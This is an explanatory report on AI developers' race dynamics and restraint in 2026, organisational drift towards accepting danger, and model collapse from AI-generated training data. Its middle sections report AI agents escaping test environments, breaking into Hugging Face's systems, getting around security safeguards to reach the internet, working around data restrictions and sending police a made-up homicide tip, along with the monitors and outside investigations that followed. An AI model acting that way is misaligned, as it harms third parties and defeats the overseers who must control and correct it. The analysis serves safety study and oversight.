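Some frontier developers have written safety policies that take rivals' behavior into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating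 the danger, Anthropic's own contribution would be small.

That reasoning is a version of the race argument's third premise, that each developer counts only part of the harm. If every company adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. The clauses permit this reaction, but they do not show that any company has done so.

Companies also make restraint conditional on their rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several leading developers in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also wanted a credible way to check that the others had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Such a condition can keep a race going while each company waits for the others to stop, but it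 could also help restraint spread once it begins.

### Restraint in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei cited AI's growing role in building new AI and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The plan has three steps:

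1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step of Amodei's plan, which provides for auditing but would not slow the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The second step would slow the race, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Auditing may still be a precondition for slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, mutual restraint can fail if a firm can speed up for long without its rival noticing, and evaluators inside each company would make a speed-up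 harder to hide.

Delays in training affect the race more directly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model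 in its own research.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the gap is three months, the delay is half of it.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive and investor pressure. If a developer completed a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by at most half. The real effect would be smaller, because research can continue with older models.

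None of this yet shows that restraint spreads from one company to another. OpenAI delayed training after a failure of its own security, and Amodei says Anthropic's delay was a precaution. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become, but proposing rules for the whole industry is different from matching a rival's delay.

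### The race to the top

In the longer term, Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media can exert similar pressure. Competition would then lead each company to take more care because its rivals do.

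The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which points out that it published the first policy of its kind in September 2023 and that more than 16 companies later committed to safety plans. But the companies made those commitments ahead of an international AI summit, so government pressure may explain them as well as competition does. A company also gives up less by copying a rival's safety plan than by copying its six-week delay.

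Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A single morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence that investors reward safety, and AI shares had fallen in September, when the industry's leaders first called for a slowdown.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The first race doesn't justify the second if even the best safety practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees,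 though he thinks the example has less influence.

### Whether commercial stakes will win

Sceptics doubt that AI companies can hold back when so much money is at stake. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day, but still considers a slowdown hard to achieve. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars at the time, and Martin expected the market's reaction to discourage any slowdown.

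Others question Anthropic's motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning. He also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's call in June was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

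The delays are the best evidence against the charge of insincerity. A company that slows down alone puts its lead at risk, whereas a rule that slowed every company equally might protect that lead. Anthropic has now slowed down alone for six weeks, and Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering. The losses from these delays are real, though small compared with the money at stake. Amodei wants legislation that would bind every frontier developer, and does not claim that goodwill will be enough.

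Martin describes companies that are unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage, and calls their situation "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, a company would race even if it knew that its rival would hold back. If Martin's description is accurate, the situation is more hopeful, because credible checks on each company's pace could lead the others to slow down. But if the companies would race regardless, such checks could only document the race, and slowing it would take binding limits.

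## How organisations come to accept danger

A company's precautions can also weaken through its own routines, without pressure from competitors. The best-known account of this comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The space shuttle Challenger was lost because an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, failed. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned NASA that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast. Managers overruled them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings in the years before, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the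 shuttle could tolerate it. Pressure from a slipping schedule also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual process by which a breach of a safety norm comes to count as normal because no disaster has followed. As a loop, it has four steps:

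1. A flight, or the release of a product, ends without disaster.
2. The organisation becomes more confident in its precautions.
3. It trims them, or tolerates a fault that it would once have fixed.
4. The next release also ends without disaster, and the thinner margin becomes the new standard.

If an organisation compares each release only with the one before, every step looks small, and it can miss how far it has moved from its original standard. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the result "drift into failure", in which under competitive pressure, each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify.

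A made-up example shows how far the drift can go unnoticed. Suppose that a company's first release carries a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, and that after each release without a disaster the company trims its checks, which multiplies the risk by 1.1 (the loop gain). By the thirtieth release the risk is 1.6 per cent, sixteen times what it was, yet there is an 85 per cent chance that none of the thirty releases has caused a disaster. By the fiftieth, the risk is nearly 11 per cent, and the chance that there has been no disaster is still 30 per cent. A disaster would make the company more careful, but only after people had been harmed.

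### What a clean record proves

If each release carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of thirty releases without a disaster is 74 per cent. If each carries a 0.1 per cent risk, the chance is 97 per cent. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence about which risk is the real one. Someone who started out thinking the two risks equally likely should, after thirty clean releases, think the lower risk only 57 per cent likely.

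Ruling out a 1 per cent risk per release with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 clean releases in a row. At the same confidence, thirty clean releases rule out only risks above about 9.5 per cent. Both figures assume that every release carries the same risk, but each new AI model differs from the last and is usually more capable. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend treating past releases as precedent rather than proof, and requiring new safety evidence for each generation of models.

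Near misses give an organisation much more evidence. If they happen ten times as often as disasters, thirty releases have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one near miss when the risk of disaster is 1 per cent per release, compared with 26 per cent when the risk is 0.1 per cent. The organisation loses this advantage if it overlooks most of its near misses or stops treating them as warnings. NASA's engineers had this kind of evidence in the eroded O-rings, but normalisation led NASA to treat it as a reason for confidence.

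### The firefighting trap

A second loop can make an organisation less safe even if nobody becomes overconfident. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes this loop, based on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil. When output falls short, managers can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve how the work is done. Improvement has more lasting effects, but they take months or years to appear. Overtime raises output at once, but when people can't work any longer hours, they cut back on maintenance, training and documentation.

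Skipping maintenance works at first, because neglected machines keep running for a while. Then breakdowns increase, output falls, and staff have even less time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap". A manager at an electronics plant told them that supervisors were always too busy keeping the line going to find out why problems arose, and described "a kind of snowball effect".

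In a simple case, the loop gain is the number of hours of repairs that one hour of prevention saves. Suppose an unexpected breakdown takes ten hours away from prevention. If each of those hours would have saved half an hour of repairs, the breakdown leads to five more hours of repairs. Those hours also come out of prevention and lead to another two and a half, and the disturbance dies out. If each hour would have saved two, the extra repairs grow to twenty hours, then forty, until no time for prevention remains. The gain is above 1 when an hour of prevention saves more than an hour of repairs, which is also when prevention is worth doing, so the trap is most dangerous where prevention is most valuable. The loop can also run in the other direction, because time saved on repairs can go into more prevention. In the successful companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often reserved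 the saved time for that purpose.

Managers rarely notice the trap, because the evidence they see misleads them. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, each member of a team falls six hours short of the required work each week, and the manager applies pressure. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees all six hours, concludes that the workers had been slacking, and so estimates the effect of pressure at three times its true size. Workers also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting "the liars' club", because each of them hid defects in the hope that somebody else's would be found first. People who rescue troubled projects then get promoted, and they tend to favour others like themselves.

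Repenning and Sterman observed these links inside working companies, so their research is better evidence for a whole loop than a reconstruction after a disaster. But they relied heavily on interviews, and studied productivity and quality more than safety. *The Capability Trap* extends the theory to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis and to American health care. No one has done a comparable study inside a frontier AI developer. Such a study would have to distinguish investigating the latest incident from preventing the next, because staff who are busy with the first may have no time for the second.

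### How drift differs from deliberate corner-cutting

Executives sometimes knowingly take dangerous shortcuts because they are profitable. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" explanation of corporate failure. According to Vaughan, this explanation does not fit *Challenger*, because the people who approved the launch believed it was safe. People in the firefighting trap may know they are neglecting prevention, but they do not choose the decline that follows and often misunderstand its cause.

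The difference affects the remedy. A large fine may deter a company that weighs the cost of an accident against the profit from a shortcut. It will have less effect on managers who see no danger, or on staff who have too little time. More rules may not help either, since Barkett and colleagues argue that normalisation works through official procedures, while staff complete every required review and form.

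A useful way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the people in charge would have acted differently if they had understood the risk. Concealment is a poor test, because the engineers in the "liars' club" hid their defects without any plan to endanger anyone, while NASA's engineers documented the O-ring damage openly.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They name four mechanisms behind it and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

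**Production pressure**, which comes partly from competition between developers, makes safety work look like an obstacle. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened core safety commitments, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest (2026). That is evidence of pressure but not of normalisation, because Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons. Normalisation would look more like staff gradually ceasing to apply a requirement that was still official policy. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training in the autumn of 2026, so developers do not always give in to the pressure.

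**False assurance** means treating past success as proof of safety. The news site SOFX reported that Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". Much of its confidence came from past success, since the model was similar to earlier ones that had been widely used without signs of such behaviour. But Anthropic's assessment also examined specific ways sabotage might occur.

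In January 2026 an early version of the same model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, which shows that its knowledge of what its models had done was incomplete. The incident does not show that the model intended to sabotage anything, because its instructions had described a simulation with no internet access.

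Another overlooked gap led Anthropic to revise a published risk rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's February risk report omitted the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely. Its decision to publish the correction suggests that it was not simply growing more confident.

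**Structural secrecy** is Vaughan's term for how an organisation's divisions keep safety information from the people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators had handled minor anomalies informally for years, so warnings never reached anyone with the authority to act. In AI, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left frontier developers and publicly complained that the companies put products ahead of safety. These accounts are first-hand, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

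The incidents of 2026 provide more direct evidence. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the models' open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. The company found them only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

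In a smaller case, a false police tip sat unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for about ten weeks. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Police learned of it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), and called the delay "unacceptable".

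Anthropic took 72 of those 81 days to notice and another nine to tell the police. Most of the delay therefore arose because nobody had read the log containing the information, rather than because Anthropic decided to keep quiet. This fits structural secrecy only loosely, since there is no sign that a manager ignored a warning or that one department kept it from another.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions on data. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported earlier. In the murder case, though, the harm was small partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. The company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations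 until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

**Eroded oversight** is perhaps the most advanced of these mechanisms in AI, according to Barkett and colleagues. In the Boeing case, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis it was supposed to supervise, and its managers overruled their own engineers. AI developers likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. But "erosion" implies that oversight was once strong, and AI has never had an equivalent of the aviation regulator. The evidence better supports the claim that oversight is weak, which is serious enough, than the claim that it is getting weaker, and in 2026 outside investigators gained access they had not had before.

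### What the Hugging Face incident showed about outside checks

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had isolated the agents to test them safely, but its monitoring did not reveal in time that the isolation had failed.

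An earlier warning had come in May, when METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping test environments. As with the O-rings, staff had recorded repeated anomalies and work continued, but the parallel holds only if developers had come to regard such incidents as acceptable. The number of incidents alone cannot show that, and the companies had given METR non-public information for its report, which suggests they were not indifferent.

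After the attack, METR said that a proper investigation would let outsiders run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months. Under OpenAI's more limited arrangement, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

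The investigators studied what the agents had done. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and they did not check OpenAI's separate report. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about the models, but much less about the organisational failure, such as why OpenAI took a week to recognise what was happening or whether its remedies would work. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it began while OpenAI was still working out the facts. For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for eight weeks, with a possible extension.

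Barkett and colleagues would go further, using as their model the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full. They also recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reporting, which would give staff less reason to hide problems.

### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that companies are drifting towards accepting more danger. A company that rewrites its safety policy may instead be learning from experience. To distinguish the two, they suggest comparing the timing of many such revisions. Learning should produce changes that follow new safety information, whereas drift should produce more permissive policies after competitive events.

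The record of 2026 contains both patterns. Anthropic's loosening in February followed competition. After the summer's incidents, it tightened its checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. This response is a balancing loop, because incidents lead to more care. The false murder tip does not show that the new checks failed, because the model sent it before Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July.

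So far, the evidence covers only part of the normalisation loop. One developer has partly based its confidence on a clean record, but no study has shown that this confidence led it to reduce its safety margins, or that the reduced margins became the standard for the next release. The February change came with a different explanation. Internal records of how many checks a developer ran before each release, and of how it classified its near misses, could show whether either happened.

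### Objections from organisations that do not fail

The main weakness of the case for drift is that it relies heavily on disasters. Investigators who know that a shuttle exploded can easily pick out the decisions that led to the explosion. If they searched a successful company's files as thoroughly, they might find just as many missed deadlines, tolerated faults and overruled engineers. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were unusually full, and accept that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, from health care to rail. Drift may therefore be a widespread danger, or it may be so common that finding it does little to predict which organisation will have a disaster.

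Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres and naval aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with remarkably few catastrophes. Their staff treat small errors as warnings, and in an emergency the person who knows most may take charge, whatever their rank. If these organisations can resist the drift towards accepting danger for decades, it is not inevitable.

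The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may even add to the danger by making the system more complex. Such accidents can happen without drift or a feedback loop. Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island. Barkett and colleagues emphasise the informal habits that came before that accident, but regard the two explanations as complementary.

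The clean-record calculation helps to judge between these views. Air traffic controllers handle millions of flights a year, so their record is strong evidence that careful organisation works. A system that has run only a few dozen times without catastrophe could be reliable or lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident, and found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow.

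The AI incidents of 2026 do not fit Perrow's theory especially well. Complexity may have contributed to them, but the coupling was loose, since the Hugging Face attack went on for days and people could have stopped it if they had recognised it. Better monitoring would have helped. AI developers have made few major releases, but unlike NASA, they have hundreds of millions of transcripts they can search for near misses. Anthropic's widest search came about seven months after the January incident, while a high-reliability organisation would search daily.

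## What happens when models learn from AI-made text and images

Epistemic degradation can start in the data AI systems learn from. Developers train models on text and images from the web, and a growing part of that material comes from earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each model learns from the output of the one before, models can lose accuracy and variety over the generations. They called this model collapse.

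### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose that heights in a town follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 cm. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 100. A first model fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 residents and generates 100 imaginary heights from that curve. A second model fits its own curve to the imaginary heights alone and generates 100 more, and so on.

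The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. For a bell curve, this means using the sample's average as the centre and the average squared distance from that centre as the variance. The variance tends to come out slightly too small, because the points lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With *n* samples, its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true value, so with 100 samples the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value.

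The average also drifts, and by then it is typically about 8 cm from the true value. Each generation inherits all the previous errors (a loop gain of 1) because no new measurement corrects them. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) simulated 25 such runs with 100 samples per generation. The spread shrank towards zero in every run, while the averages settled at different values.

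Most runs keep less than 37 per cent of the variance, because a few runs that keep much more pull up the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13 per cent is left after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns that averages over many chains of models can hide a loss of variety that is very likely in any single chain. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of each run still eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because random rises and falls do not cancel out when they multiply. For example, a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent of the original value.

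Rare cases disappear first. If the average height stays at 170 cm and the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value, the share of people within 5 cm of the average rises from 38 to 59 per cent, while the share taller than 190 cm drops from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100. Someone who looked only at typical outputs would notice little wrong.

A word that happens not to appear in one generation's text is lost permanently, because the next model assigns it a probability of zero. Suresh and colleagues' formula gives a word that occurred once in the original text about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. A word that occurred ten times has an 82 per cent chance, and one that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

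Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation of the model on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

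### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation throws away everything that came before. Real developers don't do this, since the old web does not disappear when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, errors rose with every generation. When the new stories joined the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of OpenAI's models, so "real" data here only means data from outside the loop.)

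A simple linear model shows why accumulating data limits the error while replacing it does not. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds as much squared error as the first, so after 50 generations the error is 50 times as large. If data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up 1/*i* of the pool in generation *i* and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first generation, which never exceeds 1.65 times. In the bell-curve example, accumulation would hold the expected variance at about 98 per cent of its starting value indefinitely.

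The size of the pool alone does not explain this. If developers discarded the old data but generated a larger synthetic set each time, the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but reaches only 4.5 after 50 generations.

Keeping earlier data when adding AI-made data protects accuracy better than variety. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on all the accumulated data still varied major features but stopped producing details such as glasses. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image models trained on their predecessors' output shifted within several generations from generating new pictures to copying their training pictures. Choosing a more varied training set slowed this shift.

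Some researchers remain far more pessimistic. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which they say is generally considered irreversible. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Part of the dispute is over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, but another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

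Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure under realistic conditions. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but they can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

### How much real data is enough?

Developers cannot reliably tell human text from AI text, so they may have to train on a mixture of the two. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) gives an exact criterion for when a simple model can still learn the true distribution from such a mixture. The model fits a bell curve to a pool of data that grows each round by an unlabeled batch of real and generated samples. In each round, the new real samples make up some fraction of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges on the true one if the sum of these fractions over all rounds is infinite,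 but not if it is finite.

Any fixed share of real data passes this test, even 1 per cent. The share may also shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of equal size, round *t* supplies roughly 1/*t* of the pool, and a real share of about 1/ln *t* is then enough. That is roughly 14 per cent in the thousandth round and 7 per cent in the millionth. A share of 1/√*t*, which falls to 3 per cent and then 0.1 per cent in the same rounds, is too small. With that share, the error stays bounded because the data accumulate, but it settles above zero.

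Avoiding collapse in the long run is a weak guarantee, though, because improvement can be extremely slow. With only real data, doubling the amount halves the squared error of the estimated average. If 90 per cent of each new batch is synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. The theorem also covers only bell curves. Turgeman and Tirer's experiments with a small image model mostly matched it, but at high synthetic shares the model eventually stopped improving.

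### Why frontier models have kept improving

AI-made text has been spreading across the web for several years, yet frontier models have continued to improve. This is partly because developers add fresh data to the data they already have. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15 trillion over three versions, and that leading developers already hold data collected before AI text was common.

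It also helps that developers filter their data and that people tend to publish only the AI outputs they like. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026), a perfect filter could stabilise repeated training and might produce better models than raw data would.

Filtering comes closest to perfect when a computer can check the answers, as it can by verifying a formal proof or running a program against its tests. If a model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems and a checker removes every failure, the next model can learn from solutions that are all correct. The checker adds information that the first model lacked about which of its answers were right. But it doesn't test for variety, so it would accept a thousand solutions that all use the same method. Most history, advice and reporting can't be checked this way.

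A poor filter can do harm. Qiao and colleagues studied organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that can't pool their data and must judge synthetic data against their own narrow records. A hospital that treats mostly adults might discard realistic records of children because they differ from its own. The researchers proved that, in a bell-curve model, such filtering drives variety to zero even when all the old data are kept.

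It is uncertain how much each of these factors contributes in frontier models, because developers now disclose little about their training data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, found hardly any specific information about this data in technical reports published after 2023.

### Small languages and rare knowledge

A worse model is mainly its developer's problem until people rely on it for knowledge they can't easily get elsewhere. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events in the data often matter most to marginalised groups. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes a theory that model collapse will lead to "knowledge collapse", a continuing narrowing of ideas across society. For that to happen, AI output must enter the public record, later models must train on it and get worse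 as a result, and people must then learn from those models.

Small languages seem especially exposed, because human text can be plentiful on the web overall but scarce in one language. Suppose that half of the web is human writing, but that a small language has 1,000 pages by its speakers and 99,000 machine translations. A model would learn that language from data that is 99 per cent synthetic, the level at which learning almost stops in Turgeman and Tirer's model. Errors in the translations could then pass into the next model's translations. A quality filter built for large languages might make things worse by discarding genuine but unusual text, as in Qiao and colleagues' work on hospitals.

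This is a reasonable inference from the mathematics, but none of these studies followed an actual small language through successive models, so the feedback into training is plausible but unproven. The same is true of rare knowledge in large languages, such as knowledge of a local craft or an uncommon disease.

Models also learn from one another's output, which may matter more for society than the decline of any single model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model in a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. It collapses if any chain of training data leads back to models with no stable source. In Vu and colleagues' experiments, language models that trained on each other's output learned ideas missing from their own data but also grew more alike. If all models make the same mistake, users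 can no longer catch it by asking another model.

### Fewer questions asked in public

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It was already declining, so chatbots are not the only cause. When a programmer asks a chatbot, no one else can see the answer, whereas an answer on the site could help thousands of people. Wikipedia faces a similar risk, since readers who get its facts from a chatbot have less reason to visit the site, where they might have become editors.

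The path by which AI text can return to models as training data is partly documented. Vu and colleagues list several early language models whose developers named Wikipedia or Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as training data. AI text has also entered such sites, and the same researchers cite an estimate that it makes up as much as 40 per cent of content on popular ones such as Quora. This evidence shows that AI text can reach later models, but not that fewer human answers, or more AI ones, have made any of those models worse.

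If models got worse at new topics for lack of human answers, some people would presumably go back to asking other people, which would be a balancing loop. The more worrying loop, which doesn't involve training, starts when fewer people visit a site. Questions then wait longer for an answer, which gives the remaining visitors a reason to leave as well.

Developers may also escape the shortage even if it still affects the public. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of people's interactions with AI would become increasingly valuable, and Meta says it trained Llama 4 partly on information from its own products and services. Knowledge that people once shared openly could then keep improving models while becoming harder for anyone outside the companies to read, check or correct.

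### The flood of papers at arXiv

Science has a similar public record in arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the cap as a stopgap and said that AI tools were helping to drive the increase in submissions.

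Some early models, including the first Llama, were trained partly on arXiv papers, so AI-assisted papers posted there could end up in the training data of later models. Nobody has shown that such papers have damaged a later model, and we can't tell from the growth in the number of papers how many of the new ones are bad. Some may be good research that AI helped to produce faster.

The immediate problem is that staff and volunteer moderators have limited time. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for them. If moderators have less time for each paper, more weak ones will get through, and authors who notice may submit more of them. The cap is meant to prevent that loop, though it also limits prolific authors who do careful work.

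The first results of the preprint server's cap on submissions per author are ambiguous. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at about 42,000, about 4 per cent above September's. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. The cap also cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

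## How people and chatbots reinforce each other's beliefs

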